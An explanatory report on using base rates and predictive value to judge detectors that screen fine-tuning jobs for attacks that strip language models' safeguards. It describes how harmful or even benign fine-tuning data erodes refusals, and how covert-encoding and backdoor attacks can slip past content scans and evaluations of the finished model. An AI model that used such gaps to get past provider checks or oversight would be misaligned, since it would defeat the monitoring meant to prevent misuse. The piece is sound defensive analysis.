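# Base rates and predictive value in screening fine-tuning jobs for attacks

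## Fine-tuning services and the checks a job passes through

Several companies that sell access to large language models also let customers fine-tune them, which means training a model further on examples the customer supplies. This training can weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can submit data chosen to do this. Providers therefore screen fine-tuning jobs, which raises a problem long familiar in medicine. When a disease is rare, most of the positive results from even a good test can come from healthy people. The probability that a positive result is correct depends on the test's error rates and on the base rate, the share of the tested population that has the disease. Attacks are probably rare among fine-tuning jobs, so a provider needs both to work out how likely a flagged job is to be an attack.

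### From uploaded examples to a new model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. According to Google Cloud, the process changes the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. Customers use fine-tuning to sort documents into categories, get summaries in a fixed format, or give a chatbot a particular manner.

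The customer uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and waits. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* gives three or four hours as the typical wait on Amazon's Bedrock service. The customer then gets a new model to call over the internet. If the model is closed, the weights stay on the provider's machines throughout. Jobs vary widely in size. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, while Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million for some Gemini models.

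Fine-tuning can damage safeguards, even when the data is harmless, because providers train refusals into the same weights that the customer's job then alters. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, then tested them with harmful requests from a standard benchmark. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly everything gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests, though this figure may not carry over to a commercial model with heavier safety training. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a customer who checked only whether the model still did its job might notice little.

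Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. The signal for refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance now rose earlier and ended higher, and the last layers favoured compliance. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Training examples picked at random did about as much damage as examples picked because they conflicted with the safety training. If that holds generally, there may be no bad rows for a data check to find.

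The damage is also hard to predict from one job to the next. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pass over harmless data changed models' willingness to comply by amounts that depended on the language of the data, the model, and the language of the test. Ordinary public instruction datasets can cause this damage, according to the review of earlier work in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026).

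### Harmful intent and harmful outcome

An attack job is a fine-tuning job that someone submits in order to remove or bypass the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes the usual case, in which an adversary uploads a dataset through the provider's ordinary interface, receives a fine-tuned model, and asks it for help with something harmful. The attacks collected in the paper include covert encodings and backdoors. A benign job is one submitted for a legitimate purpose, even if it accidentally weakens the safeguards.

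These definitions depend on the customer's intent, but a detector might instead look for a model that has become less safe, whatever the customer wanted. If a bank fine-tunes a model on a few hundred of its own support chats, meaning no harm, the resulting model may still answer questions that the original would have refused. A hostile customer's attack can also fail and leave the model safe.

Some customers have good reasons to want a less restricted model, which further complicates screening. AWS announced in *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) that organisations with an approved business case can adjust the moderation of two Amazon models in areas that include safety and security. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science research. Attacks and benign jobs can also use similar data. Egler and colleagues' attacks include a set of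 insecure computer code, and their benign jobs include a set of insecure code written for teaching.

The flag on the bank's job is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find malicious customers, but correct if it is meant to find unsafe models. Egler and colleagues attribute part of their detector's error to its finding real, unintended weaknesses in some benign models. Their ground rules forbid disrupting legitimate customers but make an exception for jobs that do harm by accident. The same detector, run on the same jobs, will therefore look more precise to someone who counts unsafe models than to someone who counts attackers. Judged by intent, the flag on the bank's job is a false positive, though the provider may still be right to hold the model back.

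### The uploaded data, the finished model and later use

The provider can check the bank's job at three points. At the first, it has only the uploaded file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described this check in early 2025 for models in the GPT-4 family. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job.

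A content scan of this kind works well against openly harmful data. It is much weaker against data that is harmful as a set but not in any single example. Basic content moderation caught none of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues assembled. A scan would also pass the bank's chats, correctly, since the bank means no harm, but it would not detect what the training will do to the model.

So the second check looks at the finished model before release. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories:

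- advice that breaks its policies, instructions for illicit acts, and propaganda
- hate, threatening hate, and threatening harassment
- self-harm instructions and expressions of self-harm intent
- sexual content and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide doesn't state the thresholds. Failing one category is enough to block a model, so a benign job has 13 chances to fail. Some customers have complained about blocks they thought were mistaken.

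Microsoft's second stage is similar. The service holds a simulated conversation with the finished model and withholds the model if harmful output exceeds an acceptable rate. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft still described this evaluation in a data-privacy page revised in October 2025. According to a later Microsoft walk-through, if a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model also becomes available only after the safety evaluation. The service logs only whether the model is deployable. This is good for customers' privacy, but a provider that keeps only verdicts cannot later check how a different threshold would have sorted the same jobs.

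Tests of the finished model would catch the bank's model if it had become unsafe enough, but they wouldn't show why it had. They can also miss attacks. Several of the models that Egler and colleagues studied looked fairly safe when tested on a standard set of harmful questions. To address this, they propose an auditing agent, a language model with tools that inspects both the fine-tuning data and the resulting model and gives a risk score.

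For Google and Amazon the published safety measures sit mostly at the third point, later use. The evaluation in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* is optional and measures qualities such as fluency. Either company may of course screen jobs without advertising it. What they do describe is monitoring of the prompts that customers send and the answers that models return:

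- Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over use of its generative AI services. If they detect something suspicious, it may log prompts for up to 90 days, have staff read them, and suspend the customer. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.
- Amazon runs classifiers over the inputs and outputs of customised Nova models, with no human review, as set out in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. On Bedrock, under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may ask a customer to explain apparent violations and suspend access if no answer comes.
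- Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for base and fine-tuned models alike, and looks separately for recurring patterns of abuse. Other AI models do most of that review, with human reviewers where needed.
- OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, describes sorting requests by risk, warning organisations that repeatedly exceed a limit, and cutting them off if they persist, usually after seven days. It describes this for GPT-5 and later models, whereas its supervised fine-tuning guide covers the older GPT-4.1 family.

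Monitoring has one large advantage over the earlier checks because it stays in place after fine-tuning for as long as the provider hosts the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, classes a model's safety training as a model-level safeguard and monitoring and access control as deployment-level ones. Fine-tuning acts on the model level and leaves the deployment level in place. But monitoring judges requests and accounts, not jobs, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well a provider sorts jobs.

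### Which services remain, and what lies beyond them

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its self-serve platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning, and on 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. Until job creation ends, only established customers can submit jobs, and the share of attacks among those jobs may well differ from what it was when anyone could open an account.

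The large cloud platforms continue to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini from 13 of its regions, with more to follow. Google's tuning guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example, and Amazon still supports fine-tuning on Bedrock.

Other services work with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows customers to download the weights of certain open models, including the customers' modifications. The company reserves the right to monitor how customers use its service but is not obliged to do so. Such a provider can still check the data and the finished model before the customer downloads it. After that, the provider cannot filter prompts, withdraw access or observe any further training.

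People can modify an open-weight model without using a fine-tuning service. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) hand-picked a varied sample of small fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository. The sample includes models that their makers had trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals. It shows that such models exist, but because it was chosen for variety, it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Screening covers only the jobs that people submit to a provider, so it is most valuable when the provider's model is better than any model an attacker could download.

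### The four outcomes of a screening test

Each screened job is either an attack job or a benign one, and the detector either flags it as suspicious or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Attack job | Benign job |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP): the detector catches an attack | False positive (FP): a false alarm over a legitimate job |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN): an attack gets through | True negative (TN): a legitimate job goes through |

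With the letters standing for the number of jobs in each cell, the standard measures are these:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all submitted jobs that are attack jobs: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Sensitivity, also called the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of attack jobs that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of benign jobs that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN). Specificity is one minus this rate.
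- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged jobs that are attack jobs: TP / (TP + FP).
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged jobs that are benign: TN / (TN + FN).

The false positive rate is the share of benign jobs that a detector flags. It is easily confused with the share of flagged jobs that are benign, which is one minus PPV. A detector can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags.

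Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at or above which a job is flagged. The auditing agent of Egler and colleagues, for instance, rates each job from 0 to 10. Changing the threshold can move jobs between the rows of the table but not between the columns. Raising it can reduce false alarms and can't increase them, but it may let more attacks through. Sensitivity and the false positive rate should therefore be reported together, because either one alone gives very little information about the detector.

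Sensitivity is calculated only from attack jobs and the false positive rate only from benign jobs, so a developer can estimate them on a test set with any mixture of the two. Egler and colleagues used eight attack models and five benign ones, a mixture that no provider is likely to see among its customers' jobs. PPV and NPV are calculated from both kinds of job, so they change with the mixture. An employee deciding what to do about a flagged job needs the PPV, and can't get it from the test set without knowing the prevalence of attacks among the jobs that customers submit.

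## How prevalence determines what a flag is worth

The prevalence of attacks and the detector's error rates determine a flag's positive predictive value (PPV). People who disagree about what screening can achieve still accept this arithmetic. The standard example comes from medicine.

### Breast screening in whole numbers

Hoffrage and Koller (2015), in *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, consider 52-year-old women without symptoms, 1% of whom have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without it. Of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 positive results are therefore correct, which gives a PPV of about 7.5%.

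The test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Only one woman in 100 has cancer, so among 1,000 women the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 99. People often mistake the 80% for the chance of cancer after a positive result, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

The error rates in the example come from an American publication of 1982, and a well-run programme does better. Hoffrage and Koller report that Germany's screening programme in 2011 called back 8.6% of women after a first mammogram and 3.2% after a later one, while 10.7% of the women in the example test positive. Lower error rates raise the PPV, but the calculation stays the same.

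*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses an earlier version of the example, in which a physician in a society without books has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the others. She can get the PPV by dividing 8 by the 103 people who had the symptom, without considering prevalence. A provider that knew which of its flagged jobs were attacks could do the same. Without that count, it has to calculate the PPV from the prevalence and the error rates.

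### Bayes' rule and its odds form

The 8 true positives are 1,000 × 1% × 80%, and the 99 false positives are 1,000 × 99% × 10%. The 1,000 appears in every term and cancels out, which leaves Bayes' rule for the PPV:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The same reasoning works for negative results. Of the 893 women who test negative, 891 are healthy and 2 have cancer. In general:

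NPV = ((1 − prevalence) × specificity) / ((1 − prevalence) × specificity + prevalence × (1 − sensitivity))

In *Diagnostic tests 2*, Altman and Bland (1994) apply these formulas to a study of liver scans. Three quarters of the patients had a liver abnormality, and the PPV was 0.88. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had one, the same scan would have a PPV of 0.45.

The rule is simpler in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives:

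odds after a flag = prior odds × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the mammogram it is 80% / 10%, or 8, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, a probability of 8 in 107, as before. If the result is negative, the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

This form separates a flag's worth into the prior odds, which depend on who submits jobs, and the likelihood ratio, which depends on how well the detector tells attacks from benign jobs. In medicine, a ratio above 10 usually counts as strong evidence for a diagnosis, and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it (Deeks and Altman, 2004, *Diagnostic tests 4*). In their worked example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease, and it raises a patient's probability of the disease from 10% to 69%. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the same ratio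 would raise the probability to only 2%. The rule of thumb suits patients a doctor already has some reason to think have the disease, but it can mislead for rare conditions.

### The example provider

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a month. It screens them with Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which has access to all its tools. The provider flags every job that the agent scores 9 or 10 out of 10. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, which was too small to estimate the error rates precisely, this threshold caught 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 56, far above the medical rule of thumb.

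If 1 job in 1,000 is an attack, the provider receives 100 attack jobs and 99,900 benign ones each month. The detector flags about 56 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the benign jobs, which is 999. Of the 1,055 flagged jobs, 5.3% are attacks. The table gives the same calculation for other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Attack jobs | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Benign jobs flagged | PPV | NPV |
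|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 5,620 | 4,380 | 900 | 86% | 95.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% | 99.56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.56% | 99.996% |

From each row to the next, the number of attacks caught falls tenfold, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all jobs are benign at every prevalence in the table. When attacks are rare, the PPV is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a tenfold error in the estimated prevalence produces a roughly tenfold error in the PPV. With this detector, half the flags are right when about 1 job in 57 is an attack.

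A PPV of 5.3% means that the screen flags about 18 benign customers for every attacker. It also means that a flagged job is 53 times as likely to be an attack as a job picked at random. Both figures describe the same 1,055 flagged jobs, and much of the disagreement about screening is over which figure matters more.

Higher sensitivity doesn't always make a flag worth more. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks saved stages of a model during training for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In one test, one version caught 90 of 96 dangerous stages and wrongly flagged 7 of 216 safe ones. These rates are for training stages and may not hold for whole jobs. If they did, the example provider would catch 94 of its 100 attacks instead of 56,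 but would also get more than 3,200 false alarms. The likelihood ratio would be about 29 and the PPV 2.8%, roughly half the auditing agent's.

Lowering the auditing agent's threshold has a similar effect. Egler and colleagues report a detection rate of 60.1% at a false positive rate of 5% with the same tools. The example provider would catch about 4 more attacks and flag about 4,000 more benign jobs each month. Deeks and Altman point out that each result of a test has its own likelihood ratio. For jobs flagged only at the lower threshold, the ratio is about 1, so they are about as likely to be attacks as jobs picked at random.

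### From the test set to the field

Egler and colleagues audited each of their 13 fine-tuned models 20 times with each set of tools. Each set was therefore used in 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs, which makes the prior odds of an attack 1.6 to 1. At the threshold used above, the agent flagged 90 of the attack audits and 1 of the benign audits, so the PPV on the test set is 90/91, or about 99%. For the example provider, where 1 job in 1,000 is an attack, the PPV is 5.3%. Both calculations use the same error rates, so the difference comes entirely from the share of attacks.

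Using so many attacks was reasonable because sensitivity is hard to estimate from a handful of cases. With one attack in every thousand audits, the test set would have needed 160,000 audits to include the same 160 attacks.

Related work commonly uses test sets rich in attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has hijacked or that otherwise misbehave. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Medicine has the same problem. Eisenberg (*Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*) observed that most diseases are rarer in ordinary practice than in the studies that assess tests for them, and wanted published predictive values to account for prevalence.

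The AUROC reveals little about what a flag is worth, though it is often reported because it doesn't depend on prevalence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Abbasi and colleagues had one detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold they had fixed in training, its PPV was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

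The AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order for this purpose. When Egler and colleagues let their agent see only the training data, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.811 when it had every tool. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 23.1% of attacks, less than half as many as the full version. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider would use because they would flag a third or half of all customers.

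Another remedy is to report the PPV itself, which machine-learning researchers usually call precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with sensitivity when attacks are rare, but warns that precision misleads if the test set contains too many attacks. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether a sequence of actions will end in something unethical, avoids this problem by calculating precision at a stated prevalence of 8%. Two of the seven models compared had a precision below 50% at that prevalence. The 8% comes from studies of malicious user queries, and the paper acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for the actual rate of misbehaviour.

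All these calculations vary the prevalence but hold the error rates fixed. As *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains for medical tests, this is valid only if nothing except disease status affects the result. In practice, some healthy patients are more likely than others to test positive, and some benign jobs look more like attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary benign cases but 39% of a set of benign cases chosen to be difficult. At an attack rate of 2%, its PPV was 11.7% if all the benign cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult.

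Abbasi and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran one monitor, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two benchmarks. It caught 87% of attacks on the first benchmark and 88% on the second, but its false positive rates were 31% and 4%, respectively. At the same prevalence of 2%, the PPV was 5.4% on the first and 32% on the second.

The example provider's 1% false positive rate is uncertain for this reason too. The benign jobs in the experiment included training in Kashmiri and on the insecure teaching code, which may be harder to clear than the average customer's support chats. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the PPV would rise to about 10% if the false positive rate among real customers were 0.5%, and fall to 2.7% if it were 2%.

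### What a pass is worth

The NPV in the table is much higher than the PPV, mainly because attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, 99.96% of the jobs that pass screening are benign, but a detector that flagged nothing would still have an NPV of 99.9%, because 99.9% of all jobs are benign.

The NPV also rises as attacks become rarer, although the detector is no better at finding them. When 1 in 10,000 jobs is an attack, the NPV is 99.996%, but the detector still misses 44% of attacks. On the test set, where attacks were common, the NPV was 59%, because 70 of the 169 audits the detector did not flag were of attacks.

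The likelihood ratio for an unflagged job gives a fairer picture. It is 43.8% / 99%, or about 0.44, so passing the screen cuts the odds of an attack by a little more than half. By the medical rule of thumb, that is far too weak to rule out an attack. The example provider starts with 100 attacks among 100,000 jobs and is left with 44 among the roughly 99,000 that pass. Women who get a mammogram for reassurance are in a similar position. In Hoffrage and Koller's example, a woman can be 99% sure before the test that she doesn't have cancer, and a negative result raises this to 99.78%.

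Overall accuracy, the share of all jobs that the detector sorts correctly, is even less useful here. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the example provider's detector correctly sorts about 98.96% of jobs. A detector that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, about 99.9%, even though it would catch no attacks.

### How good a detector would have to be

The odds form also works backwards. Someone who wants a particular PPV can calculate the likelihood ratio that it requires:

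required likelihood ratio = (target PPV / (1 − target PPV)) × ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence)

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives this bound for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. The bound applies to any procedure that sorts cases into flagged and unflagged, including human judgement. If 3% of defendants are later arrested for violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its warnings to be right. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing tools between 2 and 6.

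For fine-tuning jobs, the requirements are these:

| Prevalence | Ratio for a PPV of 10% | Ratio for a PPV of 50% | Ratio for a PPV of 90% | False positive rate for a PPV of 50%, at 56.2% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 | 0.57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 8,991 | 0.056% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 | 0.0056% |

The auditing agent's ratio of 56 is high enough for a PPV of 10% at the highest of these prevalences, but too low for every other entry. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would have to rise 18-fold for half of the agent's flags to be correct. If its sensitivity stayed the same, false alarms would have to fall from 999 a month to 56, the number of attacks it catches.

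Better sensitivity can't close this gap, because a high PPV for a rare event requires a very low false positive rate. No detector can catch more than 100% of attacks, so at a false positive rate of 1% the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. A detector that caught every attack at that rate would have a PPV of 9.1% at 1 in 1,000, up from 5.3% now. Catching the extra 44 attacks would be well worth it, but more than nine in ten flags would still be false.

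Rescaling a detector's scores doesn't make its flags more informative either. A provider might adjust the scores to match the observed frequency of attacks, so that a job that once scored 9 out of 10 is now labeled 5%. The new score is a better estimate of the chance that the job is an attack. But Pollanen proves that if the adjustment keeps the jobs in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold stays the same. Only a detector that better separates attacks from benign jobs can raise that ratio.

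In another version of their system, Egler and colleagues had a further agent review the conclusions of ten separate audits, and it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. This doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite and the PPV 100% at any prevalence. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 benign job in 1,000 would usually get through a hundred independent benign audits without a false alarm, yet its PPV for the example provider would be 33%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100, the PPV would be 4.7%.

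## The view that false alarms are the main limit on screening

Some conclude from this arithmetic that the false positive rate, much more than sensitivity, determines whether a detector of rare attacks is usable. The classic argument for this view concerns intrusion detectors, programs that search a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson presented it at a conference in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and published a longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

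### Axelsson's example

Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen computers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably has other duties. The computers produce about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave, estimates that each one affects about 10 records. So 20 of the 1,000,000 records belong to an attack, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000.

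He then treats every 10 records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, 2 of them attacks. A detector with perfect sensitivity flags both. If its false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, it also raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The table extends his calculation to other rates.

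| False positive rate | False alarms a day | PPV at 100% sensitivity | PPV at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Raising sensitivity from 70% to 100% adds at most 9 percentage points to the predictive value here, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate can add 50. Axelsson therefore recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of attacks one expects to catch, rather than with the number of harmless events.

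He also believed that an officer would learn to ignore every alarm if the PPV was low, even if there were few enough alarms to check them all. He assumed that an operator would tolerate at most 50% false alarms, and thought even that was generous. His evidence came from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had yet done the experiment in computer security.

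Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Detectors that flag unusual activity had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close to the requirement, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, but he did not know whether they would do as well outside the test. In 1999 he had doubted that any detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half of all attacks. In the journal version he was more cautious, writing that proving detectors can't meet the standard would take as much work as proving they can.

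### Later evidence from networks and courts

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisited the question for detectors that don't rely on signatures of known attacks. Most of the false positive rates he found in recent papers were still around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. He estimated that the best rates had improved about tenfold in almost twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

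Erbacher also calculated how many analysts such a rate would require. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day receives nearly 120 million packets, the small units in which networks send data, every hour. At a false positive rate of 0.37%, which is good by the field's standards, the detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 alarms an hour, so each shift would need some 37,000 analysts. This staffing figure is unrealistic because many packets belong to the same connection, and an analyst could dismiss their alarms together. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when data are grouped into sessions. His calculation is a strong argument against judging packets one at a time, but a weaker one against detectors in general.

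Measurements from a working security centre, reported by Yang, Chen and colleagues in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, also support this view. According to the summary in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), *The Exclusion Ratchet*, the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation.

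Pollanen, whose bound on the likelihood ratio appeared in the previous section, examines the same problem using data from COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Among 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, the label "high risk" for violence was applied to 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Because 17.3% of the group were rearrested for violence, the PPV was 47%. Among defendants awaiting trial, and with a narrower definition of violence, the rearrest rate is usually 2% to 5%. At 3%, the PPV would be 12%, and courts would have to detain between eight and nine people to prevent one violent offence.

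One objection is that judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so data on the people they release understate the true prevalence. Pollanen answers that doubling the prevalence from 3% to 6% would lower the likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% from 32 to about 16, still far above what existing tools achieve. This seems right for the courts, but in fine-tuning the auditing agent's estimated ratio of 56 would be enough at either prevalence. If attacks made up 3% of jobs, about 63% of the agent's flags would be correct. False alarms would be a problem for the agent only if attacks were much rarer than that.

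Pollanen's other result may carry over better. People in heavily policed areas accumulate more recorded risk factors, whether or not they go on to offend, and this raises their false positive rate. In the COMPAS data the rate was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. Security firms and biology laboratories could likewise have a higher false positive rate than a fine-tuning provider's average customer, because their ordinary data contain more of the features that detectors flag. If they were no more likely than other customers to attack, a flag on one of their jobs would be less likely to be correct.

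### Blocking customers and tiring reviewers

People who take this view conclude that a provider should never block a customer on a flag alone. The example provider would otherwise turn away 18 benign customers for each attacker. Pollanen likewise advises courts not to base confident detention decisions on a label with a PPV below 20%. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that most security centres already avoid automated responses that could disrupt the business, because they don't trust the alarms.

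The same paper gives an example of this caution going wrong. In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

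Hospitals have the best counts of how many alarms people face. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. The study measured the burden on staff but not how they responded to it.

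*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders, using their records. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following months, as it should have if clinicians simply became desensitized to them. These are correlations, and the study had no way to identify which reminders were unnecessary, so it is better evidence about too many alerts than about false ones.

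*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) comes closest to directly testing Axelsson's claim about the officer. In the experiment, 51 volunteers, recruited mainly from computing courses and mailing lists at an American university, acted as junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers did not know the proportion and got no feedback.

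The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. But its members didn't miss significantly more attacks. Their median sensitivity was 86%, compared with 83% in the other group. Much of the drop in precision is due to the lower prevalence of real attacks among the alarms. If the group with fewer false alarms had kept its average error rates but received the other group's alarms, only 30% to 40% of its escalations would have been correct. On average, both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly.

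This counts against the idea that reviewers stop working properly once most alarms are false, though an hour-long laboratory experiment can't show how months of the same work would affect them. An earlier experiment with malicious emails found that people missed more attacks, but only when about 99% of the messages were harmless. About 95% of the example provider's flags are false, which is between the rates in the two experiments.

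False alarms can also reduce sensitivity gradually. When a detection rule is too noisy, analysts often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given type of attack. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was added, but together they reduce what the rules can detect. If a provider tuned its detector in the same way after every complaint, the detector's sensitivity could fall well below the figure measured at launch.

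### Log records and fine-tuning jobs

Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on his unit of analysis, and he acknowledged that the right unit was an open question. If the officer at his imaginary site instead judged each user's whole day, with 24 users and two attacks on different accounts, prevalence would be 1 in 12. The officer could still have one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, at a false positive rate of 1 in 22. The required false positive rate is about 4,500 times higher, although the officer gets the same three alarms.

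So screening by a larger unit, such as jobs instead of records, doesn't by itself make a detector better. A false positive rate means little without its unit, but the number of false alarms per attack caught means the same thing for records, users and jobs.

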